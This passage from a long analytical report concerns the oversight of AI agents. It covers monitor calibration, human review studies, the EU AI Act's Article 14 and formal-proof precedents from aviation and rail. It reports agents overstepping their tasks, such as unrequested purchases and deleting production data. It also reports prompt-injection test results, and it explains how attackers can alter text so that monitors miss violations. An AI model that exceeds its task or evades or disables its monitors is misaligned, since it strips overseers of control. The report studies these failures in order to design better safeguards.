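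The developer collects n labelled violations, scores them with the monitor and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)δ/H rounded down. When k = 1, the threshold is the lowest score, so the gate misses a new violation only if that violation scores below all n collected ones. If the new violation is statistically interchangeable with the collected ones, each of the n + 1 violations is equally likely to have the lowest score (ignoring ties), so the probability of a miss is 1/(n + 1).

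That probability must be at most 1/2,000, so n must be at least 1,999. With fewer examples, k is zero and the method blocks everything. Even with 1,999 examples, the threshold depends on the lowest score, so if one unusual violation looks almost harmless, the gate will block most permitted actions.

Ray tested 23 monitors on the 132 requests and malicious goals in AgentDojo. With a 5% target for single actions, the monitors blocked everything because each calibration set had too few violations. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better monitors, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

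The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With exactly 1,999 violations, there is about a 37% chance that a particular gate's true miss rate is above the target.

Calibrating on whole tasks needs far fewer records. The developer finds the lowest-scoring violation in each recorded task and chooses the threshold from those scores, so the risk does not have to be divided by the number of steps. By the same arithmetic, 19 tasks could be enough for a 5% risk. But the recorded tasks must be interchangeable with future ones as wholes, including their length and the way one action leads to the next. A gate can break this condition by changing what the agent does.

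### How blocking changes what an agent does next

An agent whose action has been blocked may stop, find a permitted alternative or try something worse. Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate to block its actions cannot show which it will do. Two agents may behave identically until they are blocked, after which one makes only permitted proposals and the other may propose another violation. Their ungated records and monitor scores are the same, but a gate for the second agent has to do more to achieve the same safety.

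Ray then ran an agent based on a small open model through 949 AgentDojo tasks containing attacks, with two different monitors and with none.

| Monitor | Proposed calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate still cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

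In a separate run of 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as ones that blocking created. Some may instead reflect ordinary variation between runs, since 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded against the ungated agent the first time and 38 the second. The logical point does not depend on this experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

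A gate can do better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a two-step example that Ray constructed, the second proposal always has the same risk score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the gate blocked a high-scoring first proposal and 2% of the time if the gate blocked a low-scoring one. With the risk per task held to 5%, the best gate with memory blocks an average of 0.55 permitted actions per task. The best gate that uses only the current score and step number blocks 0.86, and the best with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Before using a gate with memory, a developer would have to measure how the agent reacts to being blocked.

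### Why hostile input defeats ordinary calibration

Calibration assumes that future violations resemble the collected ones. An attacker can break this assumption by changing the text that the monitor reads while keeping the harmful action the same. The monitor's error rate on ordinary mistakes is then a poor guide to its error rate under attack.

Ray shows that if an attacker can raise the monitor's miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the risk for a task of H steps rises from δ to at most δ + Hη. With a target of 5%, 100 steps and an η of one percentage point, the bound is 0.05 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.05, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

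A developer who knows η can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, provided that η is below δ/H, which is 0.05 percentage points in this example. Measured effects are far larger. When Ray made one fixed change to the text shown to 11 monitors, the miss rates of eight rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, while the other three showed no clear effect. But testing one change cannot establish the worst an attacker could do, and how to establish that is still an open problem.

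The gates for the daily cap and the revocation rule do not read this text, so altering it has no effect on them.

### How much testing can establish

Tests can support a claim about an agent's failure rate even when nobody understands how the agent reaches its decisions. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

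The trials must be independent and representative of real use. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested Claude Code for Anthropic with 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent trials and the limit would be about 4%.

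Neither limit covers attackers who adapt to the system they are attacking, because the test's designers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of model mattered more than the monitor on this test. Without a monitor, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models, which left little for the monitor to catch, while 19% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 6%.

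Testing takes too long to demonstrate very low failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The most critical functions of an airliner may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than 300 years. If a test reveals a fault, engineers have to fix it, and the earlier results are then from a different program.

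Butler and Finelli also rejected the common workaround of combining several programs written by separate teams. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But to confirm that the failures are independent to that degree, engineers would have to observe how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as the original test. On their argument, software could still be this reliable, but testing could not establish it.

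The same difficulty arises with two monitors that each miss 7% of violations. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 0.5%. Without knowing how the errors are related, a developer knows only that the joint miss rate is between 0% and 7%. Models trained on similar text may well overlook the same violations.

Few agents need the reliability of an airliner, and a developer can run simulated tasks much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flight hours. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per million tasks would require an agent to complete three million representative tasks without failing. Hong and colleagues paid about 80 dollars for each run of a benchmark with 50 to 300 tasks. At that price, three million tasks would cost between 0.8 and 4.8 million dollars. A large company could afford this once, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.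 Three million simulated tasks may also leave out the situation in which the agent fails.

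## What human supervision catches and what else it is for

In practice, a monitor that misses 7% of violations replaces a person who is busy with other work, not a perfect reviewer. To judge a proposal for less supervision, a developer needs to know how many errors people catch now and what else their involvement achieves.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The classifier judged the same commands.

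| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. If an objection from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the testers blocked alone and six more than the classifier blocked alone.

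Testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of six. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous, which made human review less useful as a backup for the classifier.

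People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts (about 5%) than early in a session (about 17%), while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human review. Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making it the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. An engineer with access to a company's live database might read more carefully. The commands were also unmistakably dangerous. This makes the low human score more striking, but the result may overstate the classifier's performance, since it missed a larger share of real cases of overreach in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the reviewers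 or the classifier in this experiment. Even so, per-action approval would look like the stronger safeguard for routine coding only if these limitations accounted for the very large gap between the two scores.

### What users do with approval prompts

A careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not by itself show carelessness. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

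The settings people choose are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also describe users who approve commands without understanding them, because of fatigue or lack of expertise. Prompts that interrupt too often can therefore leave an agent with less supervision than rarer prompts would.

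Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because a user may reject a plan after changing their mind or to get more detail.

Experience changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions would rise anyway with fewer approval prompts, because a user who would have rejected an action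 at the prompt now has to interrupt the agent instead. The figures do not establish that experienced users catch as many mistakes as new users do.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

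This comparison agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence and would not be enough on its own. Users chose their own mode, and someone working on a live system may keep manual approval because mistakes there would do more damage. That would raise the rate of serious harm among manual sessions. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

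### Independent tests of human review

Four other studies from 2026 tested people on different kinds of error.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People in one group approved or denied each action.

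In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code which passed the supplied checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

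Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Study and condition | Task for the person | Share of errors stopped or noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | Stop actions beyond the task | 60% |
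| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Stop forbidden actions | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with assembled history | Stop forbidden actions | 76% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Find and fix hidden defects in code | 39% |
| Li and colleagues, one warning at the start | Notice a misleading agent | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues, interrupting alerts | Notice a misleading agent | 25% |

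People did much better in Yan's and Hossain's studies than in Anthropic's. The frequency of violations probably explains much of the difference. When a third or half of requests are bad, a reviewer soon learns to look for them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Reviewing was also the main task in Yan's and Hossain's studies, rather than an interruption to other work. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. For a busy user whose agent seldom misbehaves, Anthropic's figure may be more accurate than 60%.

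People approve fewer forbidden actions when the approval prompt gives them more relevant information. In one of Hossain's examples, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send `report.csv` to that auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. An ordinary prompt does not show this, so even an attentive person has no reason to refuse. Adding the exact inputs of the tool call cut approvals of forbidden actions from 55% to 43%. Adding the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps cut them to 33%. Assembling the same facts into a statement of the consequence cut them to 24%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. People also took a median of 33 seconds with the assembled version, against 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer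 legitimate requests.

The monitor that supplied these facts could also block actions before they were executed. In a separate test with two small open models, executed violations fell from 110 in 240 attacked runs to 13, without any human decision.

When a monitor correctly refers an action to a person, that person may still approve it. In another of Yan's groups, a model decided which actions to refer to the user, and it referred all seven that went beyond the task. People then approved 46% of them. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them under these rules. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomisation,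 so the exact size of the difference should be treated with some caution.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review has worked. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Their success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks. Reviewers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, where a missed mistake may surface months later or never.

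Expertise helped reviewers catch some errors but not others. Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although both groups were small. Knowing what good code looks like does not help a reviewer tell whether someone has tampered with the agent's sources, and in the study by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed compromised agents no more often than other users.

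### Automation bias and habituation

These results fit a much older pattern. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it without the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that reliable automation makes operators monitor it less. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence.

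Habituation is a related problem, in which people stop reading a message because they have seen many like it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. An agent's approval prompts can encourage both errors, since the person sees the same kind of box repeatedly and the proposals come from a system that is usually right.

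Habituation and automation bias need different remedies. Fewer prompts may reduce habituation, but they don't help a reviewer who trusts the agent too much or lacks the facts to disagree with it. To counter automation bias, reviewers need evidence they can check easily, such as a link to the step where the raw invoice rows entered the file. A monitor's summary can create new automation bias if people accept it without looking at the evidence.

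### Four functions of oversight

Besides detecting errors, a person who supervises an agent may give consent, bear responsibility and notice hazards that nobody has listed. The studies above would settle much of the question if detecting errors were the supervisor's only job.

A proof can replace human error detection for the exact property it covers, as long as its assumptions hold. The gate for the daily cap of 500 dollars checks the hundredth transfer as reliably as the first, so a person who re-adds the totals only tests the assumptions. For errors that code cannot define, a learned monitor can replace the person if it catches more errors than they would under the same conditions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its experiment if the reviewer sets aside time for a few important decisions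 instead of clicking through them between other tasks.

Consent is different because the user's answer can make an action legitimate. In Yan's study, 11 of the 34 people asked to approve every action approved the 25-dollar lounge pass. Yan counts this as a failure to block overreach, since the task did not call for a pass. But a person who wanted the pass authorised the purchase by agreeing to it. Yan recognises this distinction and measures personal preferences separately from the limits of the task, but the 60% blocking rate still mixes missed errors with real choices. Excluding the phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved, raises the rate to 68%.

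Software can enforce a consent requirement but cannot give the consent itself. A gate can ensure that no payment leaves without a recorded "yes", and a proof can establish that the gate has no exceptions. A monitor can only infer what the user would agree to, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on that question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

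A user can consent to many actions at once by approving a plan, a list of payees or a monthly budget, which a gate can then enforce. But people may not want to decide in advance, as the many "ask" rules in Yan's study show. A broad question such as "may the assistant spend money?" is hard to answer without knowing the amount and the purpose, so people might agree more readily to a specific limit.

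Responsibility means that a person or organisation has to answer for what the agent did, explain it and repair the damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates this from the power to stop an action, and asks who authorised the act, what record makes it reviewable and who may question it. Code can keep the record, and a proof can show that nobody altered it, but only a person or organisation can compensate a customer or be taken to court.

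A person can bear responsibility for an agent without approving every step. Whoever chose the agent's tools and set its limits can answer for those choices. Someone who clicked through several hundred prompts is less suited to bear responsibility, because their name in the log is little evidence that they understood or controlled what happened. It is harder to decide where in an organisation the responsible person should sit. Interviews in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggest that separate governance teams cannot keep up with the number of events that agents produce. The paper concludes that much of the responsibility has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central oversight remaining.

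*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents are too flexible for anyone to list all their possible action sequences and failures before deployment, so people have to assess their behaviour while they run. The premise is sound, and it exposes a limit of proofs, which cover only the properties that someone stated. A learned monitor can flag some unfamiliar dangers because it does not need an exact rule for each one. But its developers cannot measure how often it misses hazards that they did not think to include in a test.

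The conclusion that people must therefore watch in real time is less certain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents may be too fast and too numerous for people to monitor, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when actions are irreversible. Per-action approval seems especially unsuited to finding surprises, since most of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command. An audit may do better, though sometimes too late to prevent harm, as when Anthropic discovered the open internet connection in its cybersecurity tests by reviewing old records.

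### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in education or employment. Many personal assistants and coding agents probably fall outside that category, depending on their use.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27. According to another law firm, Garrigues, the obligations now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as toys.

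The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
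- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The Article does not impose a general duty to approve each action. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Structural controls can count towards these duties, because Article 14 expressly allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. The payments assistant's revocation flag is a simple example, because a person decides to stop the assistant and code enforces the decision. A gate that holds a payment until someone confirms it would also qualify in principle.

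A spending cap limits harm but does not help anyone understand or interrupt the system, so it could not satisfy Article 14 alone, even with a perfect proof that it holds. But the Article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and to focus particularly on risks that remain after other safeguards. On a natural reading, a reliable cap could therefore justify lighter oversight of payments, but not its removal.

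Translating the law into code does not settle whether a system complies. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a method for turning obligations, including those in Article 14, into checks that run while an agent works. Besanson says this is neither legal certification nor a guarantee of safety, because the coded rule may rest on a misreading of the obligation. The opening post of *Article 14 at runtime*, a user discussion on a forum hosted by the Commission, argues that oversight of agents needs evidence for every consequential action. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replies that the more basic question is why someone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data. Both demands can be met with a log of how the agent used its permissions and a design document explaining why it had them.

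Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. This duty may achieve little by itself, because awareness of a risk does not reliably change what people do. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants rated a medical task as the most serious of nine but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for when oversight is "effective". One practical test would be to plant known errors in the work that overseers review, as Anthropic did, and count how many they stop. The planted errors would have to be about as rare as real ones, because reviewing is a different task when reviewers expect an error in every second request.

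## When a guarantee justifies less supervision

A proof that an agent stays under a spending cap removes one reason for a person to watch its payments. There may be other reasons to watch them, so the proof alone is not enough to decide how much supervision the agent needs.

### Six premises

Suppose a developer has proved that the harness enforces its specification. To get from there to less supervision, the developer needs six premises:

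1. *Listing:* the developer has listed the serious harms that the agent could cause.
2. *Coverage:* for each harm that people will stop watching for, a checkable rule forbids every action that would cause it.
3. *Mediation:* every effect that the agent can cause passes through the check.
4. *Meaning:* the specification matches what people wanted from the rules.
5. *Remainder:* the harms outside the rules are small or reversible, or something else watches for them.
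6. *Change:* the developer reopens the case whenever the agent's tools or permissions change.

If all six premises hold, people can stop supervising the agent, but only for the harms that the rules cover. A user who stops approving transfers also stops noticing other problems with them, so the argument needs the remainder premise.

No proof can establish that a list of harms is complete. Engineers who write aircraft software have the same problem with requirements. They can check that the requirements specify an output for every input, but *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) points out that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. A developer can still make a good list for an agent with narrow tools by asking what the worst use of each tool would be. For example, `transfer` can lose money, and `send_email` can disclose secrets or commit the user to a purchase.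 The worst use of a general shell command is much harder to bound, so the premise that the harms can be listed is plausible for a payments assistant and weak for a general-purpose agent.

Coverage depends on which harms the enforced rules prevent, not on how many rules are enforced. In the three policies that Hong and colleagues examined, code could enforce 74% of the requirements, but the rest might account for most of the danger. A reworded rule counts towards coverage only if it forbids everything the intended rule forbids. For example, a rule against leaking personal data by email could be reworded to block all email to unapproved recipients.

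Mediation is the premise most likely to fail without warning, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Users can also break it by setting broad permission rules. Anthropic suspends these rules in auto mode because they would let commands skip the classifier. Putting a check where everything already has to pass helps. Gekker and colleagues suggest network infrastructure with a proven limit on how much data an agent can upload. This limit would also apply to any program the agent started. For payments, the user can compare the bank's statement with the gate's log. A payment that appears only on the statement must have bypassed the gate, but the comparison reveals this only after the money has gone.

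Writing a rule formally is a good test of whether anyone knows exactly what it means. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that formal models exposed ambiguities in the safety requirements of RATP, the company that runs the Paris metro. But a rule can be exact and still too weak, such as a daily cap on payments to each recipient with no limit on the total. A reviewer can test for this by calculating the largest loss the rules permit in a month. If the user could not accept that loss, the rules do not justify leaving payments unsupervised.

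Some of the remaining harms may be reversible, but the developer has to establish this for each kind of action. Gekker and colleagues propose letting an agent act tentatively and undoing its actions if a person later refuses permission. That works for edits to a file with a saved copy but not for a sent email. Serious and irreversible harms require another form of monitoring, and its error rate matters. Gekker and colleagues advise against using one AI agent's review of another as the main safeguard, because the two agents are likely to make related errors.

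The guarantee still holds when the model is replaced, but the other premises are less likely to hold. A new model can make mistakes that the monitor has never encountered, or bypass the harness in a way the old model did not.

| Change | Premises to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Listing, coverage, mediation, remainder |
| Wider permissions for an existing tool | Coverage, meaning, remainder |
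| A new model | Mediation, remainder |
| A new kind of work | Listing, meaning, remainder |

For the payments assistant, the argument means that nobody has to add up Dana's payments. A prompt that existed only to enforce the cap can be removed. A prompt that also let the user spot a wrong payee can be removed only if another enforced rule covers that harm or the remainder premise holds for it. The user may still want some prompts in order to give consent.

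### Forty harmful proposals a month

To see roughly how much each safeguard contributes, suppose an agent makes 40 harmful proposals a month. Twenty break rules that code can check, and a sound gate stops all of them. The other twenty break no such rule. The rates for human review and the classifier come from Anthropic's study of testers, in which people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%.

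| Arrangement | Checkable harms that get through | Other harms that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 17.3 | 17.3 | 34.6 |
| Gate only | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Monitor only | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Gate and monitor | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Gate, monitor and person | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The person in the last row adds little because the testers blocked only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Removing this person would let through one more harmful action about every nine months. If the agent makes 10,000 proposals a month and each takes 16 seconds to review, the person spends about 44 hours a month on approvals. The person would probably prevent more harm by spending those hours on audits or on a few important decisions.

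On these figures, the monitor reduces the total more than the gate does, but the gate's zero does not depend on how well a model judges unfamiliar or hostile input. This advantage matters most if the checkable half includes the worst harms. A developer can partly ensure that it does by writing rules for those harms first.

These totals leave out permitted actions that a safeguard blocks by mistake. They also depend on two error rates from one study of obviously dangerous commands, and on an invented even split between checkable and other harms. The next table therefore varies the monitor's miss rate and the share of its misses that a person catches. The 17% is the classifier's miss rate in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases of overreach, and the 60% is the rate at which people in Yan's study blocked unrequested actions.

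| Monitor's miss rate | Gate and monitor | With a person who catches 5% of the misses | With a person who catches 60% of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 17% | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

With a poor monitor and a good reviewer, dropping the reviewer costs six harmful actions a month, and the case for doing so collapses.

Let c be the share of harmful proposals that the gate blocks because they break checkable rules, d the share that a person catches, and m the monitor's miss rate. Out of N harmful proposals, the person alone lets through N(1 − d), the gate alone N(1 − c), and the gate with a monitor N(1 − c)m. The gate alone therefore lets through fewer harmful actions than the person exactly when c is greater than d. For example, if N = 40, c = 50% and d = 60%, the person alone lets through 16 harmful actions and the gate alone lets through 20.

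If a gate blocks a share c of harms and a monitor misses a share m of the rest, together they let through fewer harms than a person who catches a share d when (1 − c)m is less than 1 − d. If the gate can check half the harms and the monitor misses half of the rest, the person would have to catch more than 75% to do better. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 76% when the prompt included an assembled history, so a reviewer with good information and frequent violations could narrowly exceed that threshold. A developer who wants to drop approvals should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate and people's catch rate on the same planted violations. The most important figure is the share of the monitor's misses that people catch.

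### Aircraft, trains and automatic overrides

Transport engineers have used proofs and automatic safeguards for decades. These precedents are encouraging evidence for the methods, but in most of them a proof did not lead anyone to stop supervising a machine.

| Precedent | Main evidence | Human work replaced | Human work that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus flight software | Proof that each function meets its contract | Some unit testing | Integration testing, review of contracts, justification of assumptions |
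| Paris Metro Line 14 | Proof about the train protection software | Driving, through the automation as a whole | Safety analysis of the whole system, traffic supervision |
| Ground collision avoidance on the F-16 | Flight tests | None | Flying the aircraft |

#### Proof instead of some tests

Software for commercial aircraft must comply with the DO-178 standard. Since late 2011, the current version, DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 have allowed formal verification to replace certain tests. Moy and Ledinot describe how Airbus had already done this, with the certification authorities' agreement, for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

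Airbus calls the method *unit proof*. An engineer first writes a contract for each function. For a function that returns the larger of two readings, the contract would require the result to equal one of the readings and be no smaller than either. Another engineer can then write the code, and a theorem prover tries to prove that it meets the contract for every input. Unit proof replaced tests that ran each function on selected inputs, and it took less effort overall, mainly because engineers could easily repeat the proofs after a change.

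Engineers still read the contracts to check their accuracy, justified every assumption about the environment and looked for code that could never run. They also examined the compiler's output, because the proof covered only the source code. Airbus wrote its higher-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tested whether the parts worked together on the real hardware.

Proofs did not become routine once they were permitted. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that the agency expected developers and regulators to need further guidance and in 2012 commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to provide examples.

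Unit proof replaced only work done before an aircraft flew, and the aircraft still had pilots. The closest equivalent for an agent is to stop testing whether the gate adds up payments correctly. The precedent gives less support for removing the person who watches the agent at work.

#### A metro without drivers

Paris Metro Line 14 is a better precedent for removing people from live operation. It opened in 1998 with trains that need no staff on board. RATP had required its supplier to develop the train protection software with the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and prove that the program satisfies it.

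RATP chose this method after testing missed safety bugs in SACEM, its first software-based train control system. In the late 1980s, SACEM passed validation but then behaved unsafely during track trials, and experts found the bugs by working through proofs by hand. According to Bonvoisin, nobody detected any unsafe behaviour in the corrected system during 26 years of operation, and the software for Line 14 had never needed a modification by 2016. The Line 14 record applies to the original software. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* describes a later move to a more advanced control system.

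RATP later developed a way to prove properties of software that suppliers had already written and tested. Bonvoisin reports that the method found unsafe bugs every time RATP used it. Replacing validation tests with these proofs reduced the validation workload by about 25%, although the first use on a project cost as much as conventional methods. These are the judgements of a company that had promoted formal methods for decades and had no matching line with conventionally tested software to compare against. Still, finding bugs that had survived a supplier's full validation is strong evidence that the proofs added something.

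The proof covered the software, but the decision to run trains without drivers also depended on the track, the trains and the operating rules. Bonvoisin writes that RATP had almost mastered safety-critical software but had "by far" not mastered the safety of whole systems. A metro also has advantages that few agents have. The operator controls the track, trains can move only along it, and stopping is usually safe. A payments assistant with two tools operates under fairly similar conditions, but a coding agent with a shell and an internet connection does not.

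#### A simple controller that can override a complex one

In run-time assurance, engineers leave a complex controller unverified and add a simpler safeguard that can override it. An aviation standard from ASTM (2021) describes a safety monitor that watches the controller, disengages it if it is driving the system towards an unsafe state, and starts a recovery function.

Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. A verified checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the unverified component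 is a person sorting by hand.

The flight controls of the Boeing 777 follow a similar principle. The normal controller is complex, so it should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can change the complex controller without verifying the safeguard again. A proof about a harness has the same advantage when a developer changes the model. But Hobbs and colleagues add that although run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

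The main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014.

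The evidence behind Auto GCAS came mainly from flight tests. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.2%. That is good evidence for a backup that rarely has to act, but far weaker than a proof.

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and only their third was to prevent collisions. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Gates for agents carry the same risk, since users often disable checks that annoy them. An off switch makes more sense in a cockpit, however, because the system overrides the person at the controls. If an agent could turn off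 its own gate, the mediation premise would be false.

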